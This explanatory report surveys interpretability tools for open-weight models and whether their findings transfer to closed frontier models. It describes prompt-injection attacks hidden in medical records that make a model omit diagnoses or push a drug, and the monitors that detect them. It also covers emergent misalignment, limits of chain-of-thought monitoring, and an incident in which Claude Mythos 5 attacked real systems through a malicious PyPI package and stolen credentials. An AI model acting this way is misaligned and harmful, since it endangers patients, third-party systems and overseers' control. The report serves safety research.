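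The drawback is that the suites become outdated as their models do. Without a Gemma Scope for Gemma 4, researchers who depend on ready-made dictionaries will increasingly choose models based on whether dictionaries exist for them.

The age of the model matters less for work on datasets, because an older model can be enough to reveal a flaw in the data. Smith and colleagues note that a researcher can run a dataset through Gemma 2, use Gemma Scope to look for accidental differences between the dataset's categories, and then train something on a larger model that has no SAE.

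## What have outside researchers done with these releases?

In May 2026, the Hugging Face page for OpenAI's *gpt-oss-20b* showed 7,394,917 downloads in the previous month. Probably only a small share were for research. Companies and hobbyists use the model for ordinary work, and a single server that fetches the weights every time it restarts can add many downloads. Even this rough measure is unavailable for the interpretability tools, since Hugging Face does not track downloads for McDougall and colleagues' main Gemma Scope 2 page or for Neuronpedia's ready-made J-lenses.

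By autumn 2026, Neuronpedia listed 40 models, including 18 versions of Gemma and three models from OpenAI, and visitors could search over 50 million latents and other directions. In November 2026, its blog, *The Residual Stream*, announced 8.6 million neurons from nine models and 1.3 million "community explanations". These figures mostly measure what the site offers, and the home page doesn't list the number of users. The 7,000 attribution graphs that visitors had made by August 2025 do measure use, but the count doesn't distinguish careful experiments from students' first attempts.

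Staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI made seven of the 35 releases hosted on the site, and Anthropic Fellows made three. The other 25 came from elsewhere, five of them from David Chanin. OpenAI published gpt-oss without any SAEs, so Andy Arditi trained some.

Much of the work is small in scale. According to Lin and colleagues, Zach Goldfine built software for repeating published experiments while he was still learning interpretability from an online course. He used it on six open models for a draft replication of an Anthropic paper on emotion concepts. Other studies combine several releases. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) uses Google DeepMind's transcoders for Gemma 3, other transcoders for Llama and Qwen, and cross-layer transcoders for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. One conclusion, given in its subtitle, is that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise".

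### What fine-tuning changes inside Gemma

Ruhaan Chopra, an independent researcher, used Gemma Scope 2 to study what happens inside a model during fine-tuning. For *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra trained four copies of the chat version of Gemma 3 1B. Three of them learned from 2,000 examples each, of logical inference, mathematics or refusing harmful requests. The fourth learned to call software tools from 50 examples. Chopra then ran each copy and the original on the same test texts and compared their activations, first directly and then after passing both through the original model's SAE. A cosine of 1 means no change in direction:

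| Fine-tuning task | Activations, layer 7 | Activations, layer 22 | Latents, layer 7 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical inference | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| Mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Tool calling | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

Chopra concludes that the concepts the model represents change greatly even though its activations stay stable. The contrast is real but less striking than it looks, because two vectors of equal length with a cosine of 0.96 still differ by $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.96} \approx 0.28$, or 28% of their length. Latents also have thresholds, so a modest shift can switch many of them on or off. The study has no control with a random change of the same size, which would show how far the latents' cosine drops under any disturbance.

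The finding most relevant to safety is that refusal training, unlike the other three tasks, disturbs early layers more than late ones. The paper counts 30 flipped latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. However, the method collects the ten most affected latents for each direction of change it flags as unusual, so these counts reflect only the number of flagged directions, which was three at layer 7 and one at layer 22. The cosines in the table show the opposite pattern, with refusal training changing layer 22 far more than layer 7, as the other tasks did. The result needs a better test before other research relies on it.

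Still, a single person without a lab's resources could run this study, because Google DeepMind had already trained the SAEs and Neuronpedia had already labelled the latents.

### Traces of narrow training

A model organism is a good test of an auditing tool only if its flaw is about as hard to find as a natural one. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), whose contact address is at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, shows that the planted flaw is often easier to find.

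The study covers 33 model organisms built from seven Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 32 billion weights. Twenty had learned false facts from invented documents. Six had trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice, six hid a secret word, and one had acquired a love of cats from lists of numbers. The method needs the original model as well as the altered one. The researchers ran both on 10,000 ordinary web texts that had nothing to do with the training, and averaged the difference between their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens:

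$$\bar{\delta}_j = \mathbb{E}_{\,\mathrm{text}}\left[h^{\mathrm{tuned}}_j - h^{\mathrm{original}}_j\right]$$

They then turned $\bar{\delta}_j$ into words. They also used it to steer the altered model as it answered unrelated questions. When they asked a steered model trained on false facts about cake baking for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it began to write about a baking method.

An AI agent running on GPT-5 used these results to guess what each model had been trained for. It identified the general subject more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the models, and did over 30 times better on specific details.

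The researchers suspect overfitting, in which the model learns to lean towards a theme all the time because every training example shares it. When they removed the constant shift, the altered models got worse on their training data and better on unrelated text. Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace, but the model then sometimes learned the intended behaviour less well.

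A tool can therefore score well on a model organism just by detecting this constant shift. Anyone who builds model organisms can check for the shift with two sets of weights and very little compute. Chopra's analysis would have missed it because the method subtracts the average change before searching for unusual directions.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applies a natural language autoencoder (NLA) to the same kind of difference. The NLA's descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the word-hiding models. An NLA made for the original model worked on lightly fine-tuned versions without retraining, and its reconstructions got noticeably worse only for the largest model. On models that had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, NLAs did better than a baseline without access to activations but worse than the best existing methods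 for comparing two models.

### Hidden instructions in medical records

Language models that read medical records are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in the text or image. *What the model knows but does not say* (Hauke, Clusmann and colleagues, 2026) tested whether NLAs can expose such an attack when the model's answer looks normal. Almost all the researchers work at hospitals and universities in Aachen, Dresden and Heidelberg, and one is at the University of Pennsylvania. They used the released NLA for Gemma 3 27B unchanged, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the judge.

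They hid instructions in 50 hospital discharge letters. In one attack, a fake style guide told Gemma to write a short, reassuring summary that left out all diagnoses and medication. In the other, the instructions told it to recommend two particular drugs, including the blood-pressure medicine nifedipine, while sounding neutral. They wrote each attack either as ordinary text or as a forged system instruction, using the special tokens that mark turns in a conversation. The NLA described the activation at every token of Gemma's answer. The judge then read either these descriptions or the answer, but never the letter, and decided whether someone had tampered with the input:

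| Attack | Flagged from NLA descriptions | Flagged from the answer |
|---|---|---|
| None, summary task | 1 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| Omit diagnoses, ordinary text | 49 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Omit diagnoses, forged instruction | 45 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| None, drug task | 1 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| Push drugs, ordinary text | 39 of 50 | 12 of 50 |
| Push drugs, forged instruction | 7 of 50 | 0 of 50 |

In one case Gemma's answer was a bland reassurance, while the NLA's description included the phrase "affirming positive, reassuring language throughout". The descriptions also did better than the answers on all four attacks that hid instructions in medical images. Two physicians who read the summaries without the letters flagged almost none of the summaries that had missing diagnoses.

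The forged instruction was the most effective drug attack and the hardest to detect. Gemma recommended nifedipine in all 50 answers, and the NLA exposed the attack in only seven. On Llama 3.3 70B, the descriptions exposed the two omission attacks in 49 and 50 cases, but the judge flagged the forged drug instruction in six of 50, as often as it flagged letters with no attack.

The answer alone is also a weak baseline, since a doctor who has the letter would notice that the summary leaves out a cancer. Hauke and colleagues withheld the letter from the judge because the hidden instructions could also manipulate a judge that reads it. A linear classifier on activations is a stronger alternative. The researchers cite one that detects prompt injections with 0.5% false positives and 1.4% false negatives, and takes far less compute than an NLA that writes a description for every token. The classifier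 needs labelled examples of attacks, while the NLA's judge needs only a sentence describing each type. Nobody has compared the two on the same medical records.

A second, smaller experiment used 20 harmful medical requests and 20 harmless ones. Gemma refused 14 of the harmful requests and complied with six. While Gemma was still reading, safety concerns appeared in the NLA descriptions for 11 of the 14 requests it went on to refuse, all six harmful requests it complied with, and none of the harmless ones. A monitor could use these concerns as an early warning, but not to predict whether the model will refuse.

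### How the Jacobian lens improved in three months

Within days of the J-lens's release in July 2026, Neuronpedia had added lenses for ten more models. People also began to check the method on their own hardware. *JLence*, a reimplementation that runs on an Apple laptop chip with 64 GB of memory, reproduces five of six main findings using Qwen and Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion weights. On a question about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first from layer 25 of Gemma 2 9B, six layers earlier than the logit lens.

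The selectivity finding did not replicate. In Claude, swapping "Spanish" for "French" changed what the model reported about a passage, but it could still continue the passage in Spanish. In the small models, the same kind of swap also turned the continuation into French. The explanation given in the reimplementation is that only much larger models keep what they report about a passage separate from how they continue it. However, the reimplementation also used a simpler method than Anthropic's to identify the active words, so model size may not be the only reason.

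The J-lens gave worse results on GPT-2, which is much smaller. In the LessWrong post *J-Lens*, the older logit lens beat it at all 11 layers tested, and fitting the J-lens on 150 sequences instead of 30 barely helped. *JLence* likewise found that the logit lens matched or beat the J-lens in the middle layers of the smallest model tested. A researcher who has only a small model may do better with the logit lens.

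Errors in fitting a lens can be hard to notice. *J-Lenses for Olmo 3 7B across training*, a set of lens measurements for successive checkpoints of Ai2's open model, describes four mistakes over conventions. One was about whether "layer 20" means the vector that enters the layer or the one that leaves it. Every wrong version gave plausible numbers, and only a comparison with a published lens revealed the mistakes. Published lenses are therefore a useful check even for people who can fit their own.

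The R-lens addresses a more general weakness, the noisy readouts in early layers. To fit a J-lens, the software works backwards from the final layer, and *R-lens* starts from the suspicion that errors build up on the way. It keeps the J-lens's averaging but changes the derivatives, using rules from an older technique called layer-wise relevance propagation. One rule treats the denominators that rescale the vectors as constants. Another applies to the nonlinear function in each MLP, which in many models is

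$$\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(z)$$

At $z = -2$ the function's value is about −0.24 and its ordinary derivative, which describes the effect of a tiny change in the input, is about −0.09. The R-lens instead treats the sigmoid factor as a constant and uses the ratio of the output to the input, 0.12, which describes how much of the input gets through.

The last rule is that when the network multiplies the outputs of two parts of an MLP, the R-lens gives each part half the credit for the product. If the parts produce 3 and 2, multiplying each output by its derivative would credit each part with the full 6, for a total of 12. Under the rule, each part gets 3, so the credits add up to the actual output.

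The R-lens post tests the change on five kinds of prompt, including two-step questions, misspelled words and the first line of a rhyming couplet. It measures how often the word the model should be representing internally appears among the lens's top ten. The R-lens did better on every model except the smallest of each type, and its advantage grew with model size. The advantage was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has 284 billion weights. On a question about the capital of the country where sushi originated, "Japan" appeared at layer 2 instead of layer 14.

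An early readout of "Japan" at the word "sushi" could be a mere association that the model doesn't use to reach its answer. To test this, the post's authors removed the direction for the hidden word from the activations on 30 two-step questions and measured how much accuracy fell. On nearly all models, removing the R-lens direction reduced accuracy more than removing the J-lens or logit-lens direction, so the R-lens does seem closer to what the model uses. The exceptions were two smaller mixture-of-experts models, when they removed the direction from only the first half of the layers. The post's authors released their R-lenses and the accompanying J-lenses for anyone to use.

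In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey combined the R-lens's rules with a change to the averaging. The original lens gives every token position equal weight, and some positions produce wild derivatives. If nine positions give a value of 1 and a tenth gives 101, the average is 11, which describes none of them. The J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, fits a separate matrix $J_{\ell,c}$ to each cluster $c$, and learns how much weight $w_c$ each deserves:

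$$J^{++}_\ell = \sum_c w_c\, J_{\ell,c}$$

The learned weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The result is still one matrix per layer, so it works in any software written for the J-lens. A final filter removes words that appear for no good reason. In the project's own tests, the J++ lens revealed the intermediate steps of the model's reasoning more reliably than either earlier lens. Anthropic published it as a preliminary result.

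All these tests measure whether a lens finds a known word, but safety researchers often don't know which word to look for. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) used the J-lens to predict, just before the reply begins, whether a model would write a particular marker. With Anthropic's readout, the median AUC over four benchmarks was 0.531, close to guessing. A longer list of words raised the median to 0.717, but the result on one benchmark stayed near chance. The choice of words mattered a great deal here, and users would still have to make it even with a better matrix.

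### Who counts as an outsider?

Ayonrinde made the J++ lens in the Anthropic Fellows Program, with Lindsey of Anthropic as co-author. The circuit-tracer library and the AuditBench models came from the same programme. All three projects are public, so other outsiders can build on them. But because they were made in an Anthropic programme, they don't show what people can do with a release alone.

The programme also produced *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), which substantially revises NLAs. Bazzani was a Fellow, and Mossing works at Anthropic. Their baseline NLA for Qwen3-8B reads a single activation from layer 24. The improved version reads 28 layers, plus a summary of earlier positions in the text. In a short final stage of training, a judge rewards true claims and penalises false ones. Claims about the text became substantially more accurate,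 though the NLA became less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had injected. When they used the judge throughout training, the descriptions became vague.

They also found that longer training can make an NLA less useful. All their test scores rose in the first 100 steps. Over the next 400, the reconstructions kept improving, but the descriptions got worse at naming the method behind a mathematical answer or the period in which a book was written. A likely reason is that training rewards whatever helps rebuild the activation, and naming the method or period may help little. Outsiders who train their own NLAs can save compute by stopping early and checking the descriptions on the task they care about.

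Describing long transcripts still takes a lot of compute, so Bazzani and Mossing also tried giving the NLA the average of many neighbouring activations. Averaging helped reveal when the model had invented a fact, because the signal was present throughout the invented passage. But it made a secret word harder to find, because that signal was concentrated at the start of the reply.

People without such support can also train tools, on a smaller scale. Andy Xu trained an NLA for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. Neuronpedia found it surprisingly workable for simple concepts but could not get it to show the model planning a poem. *BioRefusalAudit* trained its SAEs on a laptop graphics card with 4 GB of memory. The recommended SAE for Gemma 2 has 6,144 latents, and its hazardous-biology training set had only about 222 samples. The paper's main results on Gemma 2 use Google DeepMind's SAEs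 instead.

Chopra's study and the medical study also used a lab's finished tools without changing them. The clearest exception among the larger projects is OpenMOSS, at Fudan University in Shanghai, which built the sparse attention components for circuit tracing.

### From outside research back into the labs

The R-lens began as a forum post, and by October it was part of an Anthropic release. Gemma Scope 2 includes more borrowed work, and some of its sources were less closely connected to the labs than others.

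Gonçalo Paulo, Stepan Shabalin and Nora Belrose introduced skip transcoders at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. Jordan Taylor and Apollo Research, then also a non-profit, had trained SAEs from start to finish on how they affect the model's output. In 2025, Adam Karvonen showed that a short final stage of such training gives much of the benefit with far less compute, and McDougall and colleagues used such a stage for some of their SAEs.

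Matryoshka SAEs came only partly from outside researchers. Bart Bussmann, Noa Nabeshima and Karvonen developed them with Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who also co-authored Gemma Scope 2. In announcing that release, McDougall and colleagues credit the technique with fixing flaws found in the first Gemma Scope. Gemma Scope 2 also uses crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders, which Anthropic, a competitor, had published.

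Neuronpedia began in the summer of 2023 as a reference for the neurons of GPT-2, using data and code that OpenAI had published. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have since used the site to present their own tools.

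## Do findings on released models hold for closed frontier models?

Chopra's results on fine-tuning are about Gemma 3 1B, and the hospital researchers' results on hidden instructions are about Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B. Most safety researchers study these models mainly because they hope to learn something about Claude, Gemini or GPT, whose weights they can't get. They can infer that a finding about Gemma also holds for Gemini, but outsiders usually can't check.

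Whether a finding is likely to hold for a closed model depends on the kind of claim. If a simple probe detects harmful requests in Gemma 2 9B, a lab can try the same method on its own model and loses little if it fails. A claim about mechanism, such as "the model finds Texas before it finds Austin", holds for a closed model only if that model works the same way inside. Claims about how often something happens are the least likely to carry over, because rates differ even within one model family. For example, when Anthropic swapped the hidden step in two-step questions, the swaps worked less often in Claude Haiku 4.5 than in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

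### Reasons to expect similar results

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind sets out one argument, based on architecture, in a review of Anthropic's paper on the Jacobian lens (J-lens). The review appears in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, by Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues.

To compute (3 + 4) × 2 without writing anything down, a model has to work out 7 first. Later layers can get the 7 only through the residual stream, so the model has to store it there. If many parts of the model produce and use the same concept, it is efficient for them to share one direction for it. This reasoning doesn't depend on who trained the model, so it should apply to Claude as much as to Gemma. Nanda allows for an exception when only one part of the model produces a concept and only one other part uses it, in which case the two may use a direction of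 their own.

The argument predicts that intermediate results exist somewhere in the stream, but not which layer they are in or how clearly a tool will show them. It also assumes that the models have similar designs, which is becoming less certain. Raschka (2026) reports in *A Few Notable Open-Weight Models This Week* that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention and 24 of a sparse attention design from DeepSeek. Kimi Delta Attention keeps a running summary of the earlier text instead of attending to each earlier token separately. Circuit tracing, which records how strongly each token attends to each earlier one, would need changes to work on those layers. The labs don't publish the designs of their closed models, so outsiders can't tell whether Claude's attention layers are more like Gemma's or Kimi's.

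Shared training methods are a second reason, and for some questions they matter more than size. In the experiments on post-hoc reasoning, for example, early probes worked on ordinary instruction-tuned models but mostly failed on gpt-oss-20b, so testing only the ordinary models would have led to the wrong conclusion about reasoning models. For questions about the chain of thought, gpt-oss is therefore a better substitute for GPT than a larger model without that training. But gpt-oss shares its techniques with o3, a closed model from April 2025.

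Researchers can also repeat a finding on several models. This helps less than it seems to. Suppose an effect appears in six out of six open models. Even if the closed model were a random draw from the same population, the effect could be missing from as many as 39% of such models, at 95% confidence, because

$$(1 - 0.39)^6 \approx 0.05$$

A frontier model also isn't a random draw, since it is more capable than all six. If an effect shrinks as models grow, six successes on small models are weak evidence that it holds for a large one. A trend across sizes is better evidence. For example, the advantage of the R-lens over the J-lens grew with model size up to 284 billion weights, which is a fairly good reason to expect it in Claude too.

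### Nanda's replication on Qwen

Nanda and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, tested the J-lens findings directly on Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 27B, using an advance draft of Anthropic's paper. They fitted the lens on 25 texts of 128 tokens each, where Anthropic had used a thousand texts. They also had to write new test questions that matched Qwen's abilities. The results were mixed:

| Finding in Claude | Result in Qwen 3.6 27B |
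|---|---|
| The lens finds a concept behind text in other languages, and swapping it changes the answer | Held |
| The lens finds the intended word behind a typing error | Held |
| The lens finds an associated concept that the text does not name | Low scores, but Nanda counts it as held |
| The model can keep a concept in mind on request while writing something else | Moderate success |
| Swapping a concept changes what the model reports | Weak but positive effect |
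| The middle layers form a distinct block | Partly: two or three overlapping bands, less clean |
| Swapping the hidden step of a two-step question changes the answer | Some effect, but swapping the answer itself worked better |
| The model plans its rhymes in advance | Failed |
| Intermediate results of multi-step arithmetic appear in order | Failed |

Nanda counts the association test as a success because it accepted only one correct word per question. When the researchers looked at individual examples, related words ranked much higher than unrelated ones.

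For two-step questions, Anthropic had to rule out the possibility that its swaps worked only because the directions for the hidden step and the answer overlap. In "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", for example, the hidden step is "France" and the answer is "Paris". The direction for "Paris" might be roughly the direction for "France" plus one for "capital city", in which case swapping "France" would change the answer simply because it removes part of "Paris".

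In Qwen, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the hidden step, so Qwen did not show the difference that counts against this explanation in Claude. Nanda thinks the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and included too many pairs like France and Paris. If so, the experiment can't show whether Qwen works in two steps, so it neither confirms nor contradicts the finding in Claude.

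The two outright failures are similarly hard to interpret. Nanda had found the arithmetic results in Claude particularly convincing because the intermediate values appeared in separate bands of layers, in the expected order. The failure in Qwen may be due to experimenter error or to Qwen's weaker abilities. A model that can't do the arithmetic without writing out the steps has no intermediate values to find, so a success on a weaker model is usually more informative than a failure.

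The researchers also found that, on ambiguous sentences, the lens often showed Chinese tokens in Qwen that mean "what does it mean" or "this sentence", sometimes just before words such as "song" or "poem". Anthropic had not reported this in Claude. Qwen's vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens that each represent a whole phrase. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", Qwen normally explains the pun. When the researchers steered it away from these tokens, it praised the nutritional value of eggs instead. Across 50 replies per prompt for puns, rhymes and requests for wordplay, Qwen recognised the context less often with this steering.

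They suspect that models trained mainly in English have the same kind of representation, but that the J-lens can't show it because no single English token expresses it. Nobody has reported testing this idea on a closed model, and the researchers call their results preliminary. Steering can also damage a model, although they tried to limit this by using the strongest setting at which Qwen stayed coherent.

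### Effects that appear in both kinds of model

Emergent misalignment is a useful comparison because researchers can measure it from a model's replies alone. In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues used OpenAI's hosted fine-tuning to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not mention them. On selected questions unrelated to code, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to those questions.

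The same training had a weaker effect on open models. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, about 6% of answers were misaligned, and many were incoherent. Later that year, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained Qwen models on bad medical, financial and sports advice instead of code. Up to 40% of the answers were then misaligned, with almost no loss of coherence, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters.

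The effect therefore appeared in both GPT-4o and much smaller open models, but its size depended heavily on the model and the training data. An outsider who had tried only the insecure code on an open model would have underestimated the effect in GPT-4o by a factor of about three. Open models also let researchers look for the effect's internal cause, which they couldn't do through OpenAI's interface. Nanda suspects that a single prominent direction represents the effect and is fairly easy to detect. If that is also true in closed models, a lab could look for the direction with a simple probe.

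Emergent misalignment, like circuit tracing and the J-lens, was discovered first in a closed model, and outsiders then looked for it in an open one. Outside research also needs findings from open models to be tested on closed ones, and only the labs can run those tests on activations. They have a reason to do so when the finding is a useful method. Nanda, for example, considers the J-lens worth trying on Gemini. But even when Ayonrinde and Lindsey built outsiders' ideas from the R-lens into an Anthropic release, the published demonstration used Qwen3.6-27B rather than Claude. Anthropic may well have tried it on Claude too without publishing the results.

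### What weaker models can't show

An open model can't stand in for a closed one in the study of a behaviour that the open model lacks. After the J-lens swap from "Spanish" to "French", Claude could still continue a Spanish passage, but the small models that *JLence* tested could not. Claude's result suggests that a harmful habit could also lie outside what the lens covers. Someone who had studied only the small models might have concluded that the lens covers everything that drives a model's behaviour, and might have trusted it too much as a monitor.

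Another example is reasoning without written steps, which Claude Mythos 5.2 can do more of than earlier Claude models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol's, meaning that a reader can learn less from it about the model's behaviour.

Nanda's review gives a reason to expect the first of these changes. A model can do only a limited number of sequential steps per token. Writing intermediate results into the chain of thought gives it more steps, so there is strong pressure to write them down on hard tasks. Larger, more capable models can do more computation before they write anything, and that might include the most worrying part. Nanda does not expect chain-of-thought monitoring to work forever.

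Some findings on gpt-oss are hard to apply to newer models. gpt-oss seemed to need its written reasoning for difficult science questions, but Mythos 5.2 may find the same questions easy enough to answer without it. A monitor that reads this reasoning could then work on gpt-oss but fail on the newer model, even though nobody had trained the newer model to hide anything. Researchers could partly allow for this by comparing tasks that each model gets right half the time, instead of giving both models the same questions. But the hardest tasks for a frontier model are often ones that gpt-oss can't do at all.

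The problem would be worse for models that reason in vectors rather than text. Nanda suggests that long training to reason this way could move a model's internal representations away from directions that match human words. The J-lens depends on that match, so good results on Gemma and Qwen would not be strong evidence that it works on such a model.

Newer models such as Claude Sonnet 4.5 are also much better at recognising tests. If a released substitute rarely notices tests, researchers can't use it to study how noticing them changes behaviour. They can train a model organism to behave differently in tests, but that shows only what the problem looks like when researchers create it deliberately.

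### How far behind are the substitutes?

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures how many days open-weight models trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he takes its score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis and finds the first day a public closed model reached that score. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models with 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323, which put it 177 days behind.

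Raschka gives no figures for Gemma 4 or gpt-oss, but earlier comparisons by Artificial Analysis allow rough ones. When gpt-oss launched, Artificial Analysis ranked gpt-oss-120b above o3-mini but below o4-mini and o3 (quoted in Willison, 2025). OpenAI had released o4-mini and o3 on 16 April 2025, so closed models had passed the level of gpt-oss-120b by that date at the latest. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Gemma 4 31B level with a version of GPT-5, which came out on 7 August 2025.

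| Open-weight model | Closed model at or above its level | Days behind on 3 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5.1 | 93 |
| Amazon Ergo | Claude Fable 5 | 177 |
| Gemma 4 31B | GPT-5 | at least about 480 |
| gpt-oss-120b | o4-mini and o3 | at least about 600 |

The last two rows are only approximate because they rest on older versions of the company's main index than the one Raschka used. Still, Google DeepMind's released models are about 16 months behind and OpenAI's about 20, not three or six. Gemma 3 has far better interpretability tools than Gemma 4 but is further behind.

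Google DeepMind's own figures also put Gemma 4 ahead of gpt-oss. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* page gives the 31B model an Elo rating of 1451 and gpt-oss-120b 1354. Elo ratings come from head-to-head comparisons, and a difference of 97 points means that the higher-rated model should win about 64% of them:

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-97/400}} \approx 0.64$$

Other groups measure different lags for the best open models. Epoch AI, a research group, finds an average lag of four months since January 2026. Mozilla reaches a similar estimate from the length of tasks that models can complete, and finds that closed models can handle tasks about 1.74 times as long as open models can.

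The choice of benchmark explains some of the disagreement. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and finds a lag of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, deliberately or not, and the questions may also end up in its training data. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its main index so that 60% of it used private questions or answers. The gap between the best closed and open models grew from 3 points to 12, though the tasks also changed. On the new index, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 and Kimi K3.1 Pro 46. Gemma 4 31B scored 4, apparently on the same version, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemma 4 31B* page. The page's Korean edition gives a median of 10 for comparable open models.

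A single score also hides large differences between abilities. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer terminal, higher than every closed model. On a related test of scientific research tasks, it scored 34% and GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Researchers should therefore compare models on the ability they are studying. For example, Gemma 4 31B is a poor stand-in for frontier models in studies of how often they invent facts. It scored −45 on a knowledge test that penalises invented answers, while GPT-5 at medium effort scored −10. In October, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48 on a slightly revised version of the test.

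All these lags are measured between public models. Raschka notes that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the lag behind the models that labs use internally is probably longer.

### Are Chinese models better substitutes?

They clearly are on capability. They have also become the usual choice for new interpretability work, even among people at the American labs. Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind, replicated the J-lens findings on a Qwen model even though Gemma 4 was already available. The three most recent entries in Lambert's list of open-weight models used for research are Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, and neither Gemma nor gpt-oss appears in the list.

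The strongest Chinese models are too large for most outside researchers to run. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, according to Interconnects' *Kimi K3*. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, so storing them alone requires at least 18 processors with 80 GB of memory each. gpt-oss-120b needs only one. Medium-sized Qwen models are a more realistic option. Qwen 3.8 27B takes up 54 GB at 16 bits per weight, which fits on one processor, and a university group can do almost any experiment on a model of this size. Willison reported in August 2026 that it scored 52 on an older version of Artificial Analysis's index, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and one point behind a DeepSeek model with 1.7 trillion weights. That score may overstate the model's ability, since open models did much worse on the newer index.

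The available tools differ a good deal between models:

| Model | Ready-made tools |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | SAEs and transcoders for every layer of all sizes; NLAs for 12B and 27B |
| Gemma 4 31B | An SAE for one layer |
| gpt-oss | SAEs from an outside researcher; a cross-layer transcoder for gpt-oss-20b |
| Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 | SAEs for every layer of several models; transcoders for Qwen3 up to 14B |
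| Qwen3.6-27B | An NLA from an outside developer; Jacobian lenses |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (284B) | Jacobian lens and R-lens |
| Kimi K3 | No comparable suite |

Gemma 3 still has the most complete set of tools, so a study that needs several on one model may have to use it despite its age. For larger Chinese models, the J-lens is the easiest tool to add. Nanda's team fitted one to Qwen3.5-397B in about an hour, using four texts and eight H200 GPUs. It seemed to work reasonably well, though they did not check it thoroughly. An NLA would be much harder to add because it requires training two modified copies of the model.

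Licences seldom obstruct research. Lambert lists Qwen under Apache 2.0 and DeepSeek under the similarly permissive MIT licence. Kimi K3 has extra conditions, but they apply to companies with large revenues or many users. However, the developers keep most of their training data private, so outsiders can trace the cause of something odd in Qwen no more easily than in Gemma.

Some dangerous abilities are also easier to study in open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page describes an October 2026 report in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates. Researchers can examine the activations of a model that has this ability, rather than infer how it works from a weaker one.

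The American releases are more closely related to the models that outsiders want to understand. gpt-oss shares training techniques with OpenAI's closed models, and Google DeepMind describes Gemma 4 as built from the research and technology behind Gemini 3. This makes gpt-oss the better choice for studying whether OpenAI's way of training a reasoning model leaves its reasoning honest, even though Qwen is more capable. A recent Qwen or DeepSeek model is more suitable for studying what a strong model can represent without writing it down. A researcher who can study two models would do better to pick one American and one Chinese model than two sizes of Gemma, because a result that holds in both is less likely to depend on one developer's training or on one level of ability.

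## What can researchers inside a lab still do that outsiders cannot?

Some questions are about one particular closed model and can't be answered by studying another. If Claude breaks into a real company's systems, for example, experiments on Gemma can't establish why. Incidents of this kind happened in 2026, and the investigations show fairly precisely which evidence is available only inside a lab.

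### Investigating an incident

In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had attacked real computer systems during capture-the-flag exercises, which are security tests where a model has to find hidden data by hacking a fictional target. Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In September Anthropic published an alignment assessment of these incidents and disclosed a fourth that it had missed in its first search.

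In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository where most Python software comes from, and fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked its login details, which the model used to enter a security company's database. In its chain of thought, Mythos 5 kept describing the internet as a simulation. In its July report, Anthropic had more or less accepted this explanation and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. By September, the company thought that the model's reasoning had been biased towards whatever let it continue.

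The researchers showed each tool output from the incident, without its context, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which classified 79% of the outputs as coming from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly treated new evidence as real in only about 1% of its actions.

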